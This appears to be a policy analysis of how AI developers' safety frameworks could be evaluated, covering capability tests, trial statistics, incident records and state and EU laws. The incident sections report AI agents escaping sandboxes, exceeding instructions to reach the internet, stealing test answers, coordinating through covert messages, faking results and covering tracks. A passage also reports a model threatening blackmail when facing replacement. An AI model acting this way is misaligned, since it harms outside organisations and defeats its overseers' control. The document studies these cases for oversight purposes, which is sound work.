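Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), it removed cyber-related material from the training data and from the simulated environments in which the model practised, but kept general coding skills. Moonshot then ran its own test of how often models could exploit real software flaws. The scores come from Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*:

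| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

Comparing the two versions of K3.1 Pro shows directly what difference the removal made, a comparison that companies' histories don't allow. The removal lowered the score by 9.5 percentage points, doubling the share of tasks the model failed from 9.5% to 19%. It also offset about a sixth of the gain the new model would otherwise have made over K3.

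Hacking ability more than doubled between K3 and K3.1 Pro, so someone who saw only the released models' scores might have wrongly concluded that removing the material was useless or even harmful.

The comparison is fair if the two versions had the same training in every other respect. It still depends on a test that Moonshot designed and ran, and the removal might have had a larger or smaller effect on other tasks. A regulator would also want to know how the other version performed at ordinary coding, to see how much the removal reduced its usefulness.

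This tested one safeguard, not a framework, and Moonshot was not among the twelve developers in METR's December 2025 count. Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and in its own test the removal lowered its model's score from above DeepSeek's to below it. This standard, like the marginal-risk clauses in Google's and OpenAI's frameworks, will permit more as other companies' models improve.

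The 81% score also applies only to the model as Moonshot released it. Anyone with the weights can try to train the missing skills back in. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that filtering the training data resists this better than making a finished model "unlearn" something. Others can often reverse unlearning with little extra training. A more demanding test would give both versions to people with the same budget for restoring the ability and compare the scores again.

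Comparing test results across companies requires just as much care. The American and British governments assessed the earlier Kimi K3 in July 2026. NIST, the American standards agency, reported that K3 scored 32% on a test of exploiting software flaws, ahead of GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model in this area. TechInformed put GLM-5.2's score at 24% and reported that the testers had switched off the system-level safeguards of the American closed models in the comparison. This was sensible for comparing the models' capabilities. The testers also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations, but to rank the companies' safeguards, they would have needed to give the American models the same requests with their safeguards on.

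### Whether AI helps novices in the laboratory

A regulator may want to know whether a model is dangerous without a safeguard before asking how well the safeguard works. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published laboratory trial on this question, which ran in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet without AI, and the other could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers switched off.

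Over eight weeks, participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions to work through tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using materials chosen to be safe. Nobody taught them the techniques. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Anthropic has said it supported an extensive laboratory trial but has not named it. It was probably this one, because Hong and colleagues thank staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies for help with the trial's design and operations. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund it.

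Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference was not quite statistically significant. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

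The trial's results are more consistent with a modest benefit from AI than a large one, but they do not rule out a benefit large enough to matter. Hong and colleagues expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few people in either group finished them, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

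Tests on a computer give a very different impression. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, describes a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on eight sets of digital tasks as those with only the internet. The UK AI Security Institute found that AI multiplied the odds that non-experts would write a feasible laboratory protocol by 4.7. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching.

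The laboratory trial compared participants who had AI with participants who did not, and those who had it could switch freely between three companies' models, so the trial did not test differences between developers. The result is relevant to every framework that asks whether a model helps novices, but it cannot show whether Anthropic's threshold is better than OpenAI's or whether either company's safeguards would have stopped anyone.

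### Drugs that improved the test result and killed patients

Resistance to jailbreaks is a surrogate outcome, a measurable stand-in for the outcome that matters. Such measures can mislead, as a well-known example from medicine shows.

In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Drugs could suppress the irregular beats, so many doctors prescribed them in the hope of saving lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether the drugs saved lives. Researchers first gave patients a drug and admitted to the main trial only those whose irregular beats it suppressed. They then randomly assigned these patients to continue with a drug or take a placebo.

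In the trial's 1991 results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, 63 of the 755 patients who took a drug died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo (3.5%), over an average of ten months. The drugs had worked by the measure that doctors were watching, but patients who took them were more than twice as likely to die. Irregular heartbeats killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on the placebo.

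The irregular beats were a warning sign, but suppressing them did not remove the danger, and the drugs had other effects on the heart. A safeguard could fail similarly if it improved a test result without preventing harm, or if it caused harm that the test did not measure.

For safeguards against misuse, several things have to hold before a better test result means fewer attacks. A simple formula brings some of them together:

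attacks prevented = attackers × share blocked × share with no equally good help elsewhere × how much the help raises their chance of success

The second "share" in this formula refers only to the attackers whom the safeguard blocks. For example, two developers' models might each attract 1,000 would-be attackers and raise an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 3%. The first developer blocks 90% of them, but 80% of those it blocks get the same help from a free model, so it prevents 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.02 = 3.6 successful attacks. The second developer blocks only 60%, but its model is so far ahead of the others that just 10% of those it blocks can find equally good help. It prevents 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.02 = 10.8 successful attacks, three times as many as the first developer, despite its worse test result.

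Testers measure only the share of attacks blocked, and they use their own attackers. The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did to develop a similar attack. But real attackers can share what they find, and a novice may need no skill to use a working jailbreak that someone else has published. The institute's testers broke the first system in its comparison in 10 minutes for this sort of reason. How quickly a developer repairs a known weakness may matter as much as how long the first attack takes.

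The formula also leaves out any harm that a safeguard causes. Moonshot argues that open-weight models can help more organisations find flaws in their own software, including older systems that get little attention. A safeguard that prevents some attacks could still increase the total number of successful attacks if it keeps other organisations from finding flaws they would have repaired.

Forecasters have tried to estimate how a laboratory result would translate into actual danger. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they considered a future repeat of the laboratory trial in which AI made novices five times as successful, and associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This estimate is informed opinion rather than a measured relationship, but it implies that the forecasters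 expected much of the effect to disappear outside the laboratory.

### Tests that go out of date

Companies used to cite biology tests on which their models did worse than experts as evidence that the models were not very dangerous, but that argument no longer works. According to METR (2026), by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The UK AI Security Institute found that every frontier model it was testing by late 2025 beat human experts at troubleshooting. When a model passes such a test, the result shows little about how dangerous it is, as Anthropic found with its own quick tests. The test also does little to distinguish developers if all their models pass.

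Laboratory trials are harder to pass but take much longer. Four new frontier models came out while the 2025 trial was running, according to one of its authors, writing for METR. Participants got access to two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, partway through, so the AI being tested changed during the trial. The results describe novices using the models of mid-2025 and provide little evidence of how much the much stronger models of late 2026 would help.

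The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year. The same author compares this cost with the $2.9 million spent on LAB-Bench, a leading set of biology questions, and considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. A law requiring a trial this long before every release would delay models by many months, even if developers could easily pay for it.

Test results also depend on how much effort testers put in. The UK AI Security Institute improved the software that gives one model its tools and instructions, and the model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Moonshot's removal of training data lowered scores by about as much on its own test, but the tasks were different, so one figure can't be subtracted from the other. If one company tries less hard than another to bring out everything its model can do, its model could easily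 look safer for that reason alone.

Bengio and colleagues also warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so their behaviour in a test may not show what they would do elsewhere.

### When companies test themselves

Companies' own trials are often very small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2025 Anthropic laboratory study with eight participants, which found no evidence that AI helped.

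Small trials tend to produce reassuring results whether or not the model is safe. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of success from 25% to 75%, a huge effect, and a company tests it on eight people, four with AI and four without. The result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if everyone with AI succeeds and everyone without it fails. The chance of this is 0.75⁴ × 0.75⁴, or about 10%. In the other 90% of trials, the company could truthfully report that it found no significant effect.

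Reflection, another AI developer, wanted to know whether releasing its Beam model would add to the existing risk, so it compared Beam with a competitor's model, Kimi K3. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices planned how they would reconstruct a dangerous virus with help from one of the two models, without knowing which. Hiding the models' names made the comparison fairer, but the trial was small, involved no laboratory work and covered only one virus. Reflection acknowledges that the results were not statistically significant.

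The choice of competitor also affects how to interpret the result. If Beam helped novices no more than K3 did, this would show that Beam added little to the danger while K3 was available, but both models might still be dangerous. The comparison would test only the part of Reflection's safety policy that treats competitors' models as a baseline.

### Whether a common test is better than reading the frameworks

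A supporter of testing could accept most of these problems and still argue that regulators can rank safeguards without measuring harm accurately. If a test exaggerates every company's protection by the same proportion, the best-protected system will still rank first. Frameworks are a poor alternative, because a promise of strong safeguards does not show how strong they are, and a company can have safeguards that its framework does not require, as Anthropic does for cybersecurity. Reading frameworks also would not have revealed that a publicly known weakness could defeat a leading system in 10 minutes.

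This reply is largely right about safeguards, at least when the differences are large. A fortyfold difference in expert effort can still show up despite a lot of measurement error. But a poorly chosen measure can rank safeguards in the wrong order. Weidener and colleagues, cited in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), argue that the share of biology requests a model refuses is one such measure. A model that refused every biology question would rank first, even if it turned away thousands of students and a determined attacker could get round the refusals within minutes.

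Ranking frameworks is harder because a regulator would have to match each result to a developer and check whether stricter frameworks go with safeguards that take longer to break. The UK AI Security Institute can do this privately, but it does not name the systems in its published comparisons or present its report as a comparison of developers. Even a regulator that knew the names would face selection bias, since a careful company might have built the same safeguards under a laxer framework.

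## What incidents and the absence of a catastrophe can show

Counting catastrophes would avoid the problem with surrogate outcomes, because frameworks exist to prevent catastrophes. But as of early December 2026, no publicly known AI incident has passed SB 53's threshold of 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and did limited financial harm. A press release from the Governor of California on 18 November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), still treats catastrophic events as a future risk.

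SB 53 counts damage from one incident at a time, so it leaves out a lot of harm that is spread across many small incidents. Anterola and colleagues cite FBI figures showing 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024 and $16.6 billion in losses, or about $19,000 per complaint. If AI helped criminals add several billion dollars to that total through small frauds, none of those frauds would count as a catastrophe under the law.

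### What three quiet years rule out

Assume that every developer has the same chance p of causing a catastrophe in any year, and that one developer's luck has no bearing on another's. The chance of no catastrophe in n developer-years is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians often take as an upper limit the value of p at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

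If no catastrophe occurs in n developer-years, the 95% upper confidence limit on the yearly probability of one is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Twelve developers over three years make 36 developer-years, so the limit is about 8% a year for each developer.

Thirty-six developer-years is a high estimate, since only Anthropic and OpenAI have had frameworks for about three years. If the nine developers other than those two and Google DeepMind had all adopted theirs in March 2025, when METR first counted twelve, the total would be about 24 developer-years and the limit about 12%.

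If each of twelve developers had an 8% annual risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe each year would be 63%. The true risk may well be far lower, but the absence of a catastrophe so far is not enough evidence to conclude that it is.

The assumptions also make the record look more reassuring than it is. Developers' risks are probably correlated. If they were perfectly correlated, 36 developer-years would contain no more information than three calendar years, and the limit for each developer would be 63% instead of 8%. The risk has also changed over time because the models have become much more capable, so the absence of a catastrophe in 2024 is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

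### How many catastrophes a comparison would take

Comparing two kinds of framework is harder still. Imagine that a lax framework leaves a developer with a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe and a strict one halves it to 0.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a regulator would need roughly this many developer-years in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

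The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.005, each group needs about 4,700 developer-years of observation. If six developers followed each kind of framework, the comparison would take about 780 years. The lax group would have about 47 catastrophes in that time and the strict group about 23.

Even if a framework cut the risk from 1% to 0.1%, detecting the difference would still take more than 170 years of comparison. Both calculations assume independent outcomes, constant risks and randomly assigned frameworks, so they do not account for selection bias.

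The existing record provides little evidence about a difference of this size. At a yearly risk of 1% per developer, 36 developer-years would pass without a catastrophe about 70% of the time, compared with about 83% at a risk of 0.5%.

### Other explanations for the quiet record

No developer had a framework before September 2023, and frontier models had caused no catastrophe by then either. Models from Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, which had published no framework according to METR, have also caused none. The absence of a catastrophe is therefore not evidence that the frameworks work or that they are useless.

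One plausible explanation for the absence of a catastrophe is that the models have not been capable enough to cause one. In October 2026, three METR researchers assessed Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or training (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). If they are right, a careless company with the same models would probably also have avoided a catastrophe.

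The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light, because they worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

The protection that comes from limited capability also fades as models improve. In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive private data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time from the automation of AI research by the models of mid-July, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to put a confident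 limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

### Catastrophes that would leave no one to count them

For events that would kill everyone, some researchers think the historical record is misleading as well as short. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people systematically underestimate how often such events occur, because nobody can look back on one. ("Anthropic" here means "relating to observers" and has nothing to do with the company.)

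If a supervolcano erupted in 20% of centuries on each of many planets, and half of all eruptions ended life, about a tenth of the inhabited planets would lose all life each century. Historians on the surviving planets would find eruptions in only about 11% of past centuries (0.10/0.90), although the true rate is 20%.

The philosopher Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that survivors see too few eruptions but denies that this should change their estimate. Let P be the chance of an eruption in any century and Q the chance that life survives one. The probability of a particular history with k eruptions in n centuries, all of them survived, is

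Pᵏ × (1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × Qᵏ

The last factor does not depend on P, so the value of P that best fits the history is k/n, the observed frequency. Thomas shows that two effects cancel out. Survivors do not observe fatal eruptions, but frequent eruptions would probably have ended life before anyone could make the estimate.

The opposing intuition comes from cases like fishing a pond with a net that has six-inch holes. Someone who catches only large fish this way has learned nothing about whether the pond has small ones. Thomas replies that this depends on why the holes are that size. If an expert had designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the large holes would be evidence that the pond had no small fish. Likewise, the fact that anyone is alive to examine the record is evidence about how dangerous the past was.

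This reply seems right for the simple model, but it makes little difference here, because a catastrophe on the scale named in SB 53 would leave billions of people to record it. Even for extinction, Thomas's argument only justifies using ordinary statistics, and three years without an extinction would still be weak evidence.

### Learning from near misses

Organisations that seldom have accidents need something else to learn from. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), by James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz, suggests studying a single event in much greater detail, with several observers who interpret it differently. It also suggests treating near misses as accidents that almost happened, as airlines do with near collisions. The paper finds near misses ambiguous, because a pilot who narrowly avoids a collision has shown both that the danger is real and that pilots can cope with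 it.

Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had a system for learning from precursors, which are incidents or near misses that could have led to a catastrophe if other things had also gone wrong. When a backup generator fails, for example, its analysts enter the failure into a model of the plant and calculate the probability that damage to the reactor core would have followed. They class the event as a precursor if that probability was at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least one in a thousand.

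The statistical gain from counting precursors is enormous. If lax developers have 20 a year and strict ones have 10, the number of developer-years needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20 + 10) / (20 − 10)² ≈ 2.4

A comparison based on precursors needs about 70 events in total, as does one based on catastrophes, because the strict framework halves the rate in both cases. Precursors occur much more often, so six developers in each group would provide enough of them in about five months, compared with 780 years for catastrophes.

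The formula assumes that precursors happen independently. If one fault tends to produce a batch of them, 20 precursors provide less information than 20 independent ones. If the count varied five times as much as the formula assumes, the comparison would need about 12 developer-years in each group.

### AI incidents in 2025 and 2026

AI developers now have many candidate incidents. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* recounts a 2025 cyber-espionage campaign in which people directed Claude, but Claude carried out most of the operations on its own. Most of the incidents that drew attention in 2026 had no human attacker. In April, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message. Mythos did so, then went beyond its instructions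 and found a route to the wider internet.

The attack on Hugging Face began on 9 July. OpenAI's agents used an unknown software flaw to escape their sandbox, an environment without internet access. They then took about 17,600 actions over two and a half days to steal the answers to their hacking test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. They also compromised credentials on four other platforms. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a hidden board where agents left each other messages, and that about 700 joined the attack.

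Other disclosures followed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Meta disclosed similar breakouts, and Reuters linked OpenAI to an earlier incident in May, when agents hijacked a German website.

Totals vary widely with how an incident is defined. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In September, *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relayed an Axios report that put the number far higher. The public AI Incident Database had reached entry 1,697 that month, about a former police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reader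 to track a woman.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 4 | Cases Anthropic found of Claude entering outside systems without authorisation |
| 44 | Cases METR documented at four developers, including faked results and attempts to cover tracks |
| About 1,700 | Entries in the AI Incident Database, which covers harm involving many kinds of AI |
| Tens of thousands | Episodes that Marcus relays, most not known to have caused harm outside the companies |

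Some public records also depend on what journalists choose to cover. OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) is an entry in an incident monitor that draws on press articles and uses AI to summarise them. The monitor would not include an escape that the press had not reported.

Regulators cannot rank frameworks by any of these totals alone. All four developers in METR's pilot had frameworks with every element in METR's earlier survey, so the 44 incidents cannot be used to compare them with developers whose frameworks lacked some elements. The most capable agents are also the most likely to escape a sandbox, so a leading developer could have more escapes than a weaker competitor even with better precautions.

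### Developers that look harder find more

Anthropic's account shows how much the number of known incidents depends on the search for them. The company first used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, while gathering material for METR, it discovered a set of transcripts that this search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found nothing else as serious.

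Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is a rate of one in 120 million. Both figures are correct, but a developer that published the second would appear about 2,500 times safer than one that published the first.

Differences in detection can also reverse a ranking. A developer that has 20 precursors a year and finds 90% of them reports 18, while a competitor that has 40 and finds 30% reports 12 and looks safer. If a regulator ranked the two by these reports, both would have a reason to look less carefully for precursors. Arnold and Llerena raise a related worry that voluntary disclosure exposes cooperative companies to more scrutiny than secretive ones.

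The detection rates are unknown, but they can evidently be low. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI how it failed to notice its agents posting nearly 20,000 covert messages on public websites over several weeks. The letter also cites an OpenAI employee who told Time that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while.

A developer's silence about incidents is equally hard to interpret. In July, KQED listed Meta among the companies that had not disclosed any containment failures, and warned that these companies might still have had some. Meta disclosed one within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

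### From a near miss to a catastrophe

Even a complete count of precursors would give equal weight to trivial and alarming ones. The nuclear programme deals with this by giving each event a probability. If a developer has 20 precursors a year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, its expected number of catastrophes is 0.0002 a year. A developer with only 10, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance, has an expected number of 0.01, fifty times as many. Nuclear analysts can estimate such probabilities because they know how a reactor's parts fit together and how often each one fails. Nobody has a comparable model of how an escaped AI agent might kill 50 people.

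Regulators may also learn little about one kind of catastrophe from the precursors of another. The sandbox escapes of 2026 mostly involved hacking, and a group that used a chatbot to plan a biological attack might set off none of the same warnings. A framework could greatly reduce sandbox escapes without reducing the risk of such an attack.

Anthropic's four cases all occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. The partner told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected it. Statistically, the cases are therefore closer to one event than to four. The models also ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products, as is normal in such tests, so the cases are poor evidence of how well those safeguards protect the public.

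Responsibility is also hard to assign. Claude took the actions in those four cases, but the partner's mistake gave it the opportunity, and a regulator would have to decide whether to count them against Anthropic's framework. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took at least a week after the agents' first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI had records of what its agents had done, but if a criminal downloads an open-weight model, or uses several companies' models for different steps of an attack, there may be no developer with enough records to trace the harm. Interference between companies adds to the difficulty, because an attacker whom one company blocks may move to another and be counted in its figures.

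Studying one incident closely, as March and colleagues recommended, avoids some of these problems because it does not require counting incidents. METR wants independent investigators to be able to rerun the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for the origins of the behaviour. They could then check whether a planned fix would address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation might take weeks or months.

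The investigation of the Hugging Face attack by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, fell short of this. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited it to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. Their report shows what the agents did, but a regulator would also need the missing parts to judge OpenAI's framework.

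### What the reporting laws have produced

Mandatory reporting could reduce reliance on what companies choose to disclose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. So far, the law has given the public almost no evidence about incidents.

California, New York and Illinois all require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", which their laws define identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm, from bodily injury upwards. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to bring it out and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face attack met all these conditions. They point out that establishing whether a model deceived its developer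 may require the information that a report is supposed to provide.

California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, took a similar view. One of its deputy directors told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either.

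A mandatory report needs to contain little more than the date and a short summary. Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. These summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services, not to the public.

The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, also requires the office to send reports on critical safety incidents to the legislature and the governor, starting in 2027. The reports will contain only anonymised and combined information, so readers may learn whether reported incidents are becoming more common but will not be able to match an incident to a developer or its framework.

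## What lawmakers have taken from the frameworks

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI since September 2025. The European Union's Code of Practice explains how developers can meet the broad duties in its AI Act. If lawmakers have learned from the frameworks which designs work best, these rules should reflect it.

California's lawmakers took a list of topics from common practice and required each developer to write its own rules on them. They could have been stricter, either by comparing the results of rival frameworks and requiring the best design, or by requiring whatever most frameworks already had in common.

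### What California's law requires

The findings that open the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) describe frameworks as an "industry best practice" that the major developers had already established. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said in his July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, that the bill's requirements "codify voluntary agreements made by leading AI developers".

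The law's main duties apply to developers that train models using more than a fixed amount of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write, publish and follow a framework covering ten topics. These include how the company sets capability thresholds, which safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased model weights, how it uses outside assessors, and how it makes sure staff carry all this out.

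Five of the nine elements in METR's December 2025 survey have clear counterparts on this list, including the three that all twelve frameworks shared. The law has no counterpart to the two least common elements, which are conditions for halting development and efforts to bring out a model's full abilities in tests. It requires developers to describe how they review risks before a release, but not what would lead them to cancel the release. The survey came out after the law passed, but the drafters could already draw on twelve published frameworks.

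SB 53 lets each developer decide what its framework contains. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. One developer could promise to stop training a model that fails a certain test, while another could promise only that its executives will discuss the result. Both could comply with SB 53 if they published these rules and followed them.

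The legislature came closer to choosing between approaches on the baseline for measuring the extra danger from a model. Developers use different baselines, and SB 53 sets one in its definition of catastrophic risk. The definition excludes information that people could already find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore can't use this exclusion merely because a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer. This baseline is closer to OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's than to the one Anthropic uses for new kinds of weapon.

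The committee's analysis links the definition to experts' advice that AI be compared with earlier technologies, such as search engines. It also lists the exclusion among changes that addressed opponents' concerns. It cites no evidence that using one baseline had identified dangerous models more reliably than using another.

### The evidence behind SB 53

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and much stricter bill by Wiener, objecting that it was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. He then commissioned a group of experts to write *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which drew on empirical research, historical analysis and simulations. Wiener expanded SB 53 in response to its recommendations.

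Most of the evidence in the committee's analysis is about what AI might do, which is a reason to want some kind of rule but doesn't help a legislator choose between OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's. In a classroom exercise at MIT, students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. Other researchers altered a drug-design AI system to select for toxicity, and it generated 40,000 potential chemical weapons in under six hours. In an Anthropic test, a Claude model that was about to be replaced indicated that it would blackmail an engineer.

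The frameworks probably contributed to this evidence. Wiener's press release quotes the expert group's finding that companies' own reporting had revealed "concerning capability jumps across threat categories". Developers run and publish tests for these capabilities partly because their frameworks call for them, so lawmakers learned something about the danger from companies' voluntary work, but not which safeguards reduced it.

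The expert group looked to the tobacco industry when considering whether to require disclosure, because tobacco companies had concealed their knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer. AI developers also know more about their products than anyone else. This is a sensible reason to make them publish their risk assessments, whether or not regulators know whose safeguards are best.

Lawmakers treated the differences in companies' reporting as a reason to require everyone to report, not as a way to find out whose practices to copy. In the finding that calls frameworks a best practice, the legislature also said that not all developers report consistently or in enough detail. The committee made a similar point about model cards, which companies publish with new models. The cards vary so much in detail that readers may wrongly conclude that some models are safer than others.

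### New York, Illinois and Europe

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared nine sets of rules in *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), including six state bills, the European code and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine require or recommend a written safety framework, its publication in some form, an assessment of risks and measures to reduce them. The four sets of rules now in use differ more in how outsiders check the developer and what it has to report:

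| Rules | Outside evaluation | Usual deadline for reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used it | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Optional, with the same disclosure | 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Compulsory | 15 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Compulsory for signatories, with exceptions | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

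The European code also covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, which the American laws leave out.

CSIS attributes the common core to "coevolution". Many of the same companies, academics and campaigners advised on several of these texts. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a group that helped draft the European code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, co-wrote the California report and vice-chaired another of the code's groups. Agreement between the four texts is therefore weaker evidence than four separate judgements would be. Much the same applies to the wording that developers' frameworks share.

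Some parts of the laws did not come from companies. The amount of computing power that brings a model under the American state laws follows a 2023 executive order by President Biden. METR's list of common elements doesn't include incident reports to a government.

The RAISE Act changed the most before it became law. Earlier versions would have stopped developers from releasing high-risk models, required outside evaluation and protected whistleblowers. New York dropped all three provisions and adopted California's definition of which developers the law covers. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", in which other states moved towards a relatively uncontroversial version once one state had passed it.

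New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, less than three months after Newsom signed California's SB 53. California's law had not had time to produce results, so New York can't have chosen to copy it based on how well it worked. The states in Volden's study of children's health insurance could see how well each other's programmes were doing, but New York could see only that California's bill had become law, which is evidence of political success.

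The European code's drafters seem to have paid more attention to what was feasible. They required outside evaluation but exempted models similar to one already considered safe, and developers that can't find suitable experts. The second exemption suggests the drafters weren't confident that there were enough evaluators. Companies still objected that the requirement went beyond the AI Act, while Bengio argued that companies should not "grade their own homework".

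### Did lawmakers learn what was feasible, or what companies would accept?

CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals failed, while more modest ones that matched industry practice became law. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had already noted that state bills were moving from liability towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in early 2026, Karnofsky similarly observed that much of the most promising regulation consisted of requiring developers to have something like a framework, but that no law had come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause. He concluded that, at least in the political conditions of the time, governments could require what developers already did much more easily than what nobody did yet.

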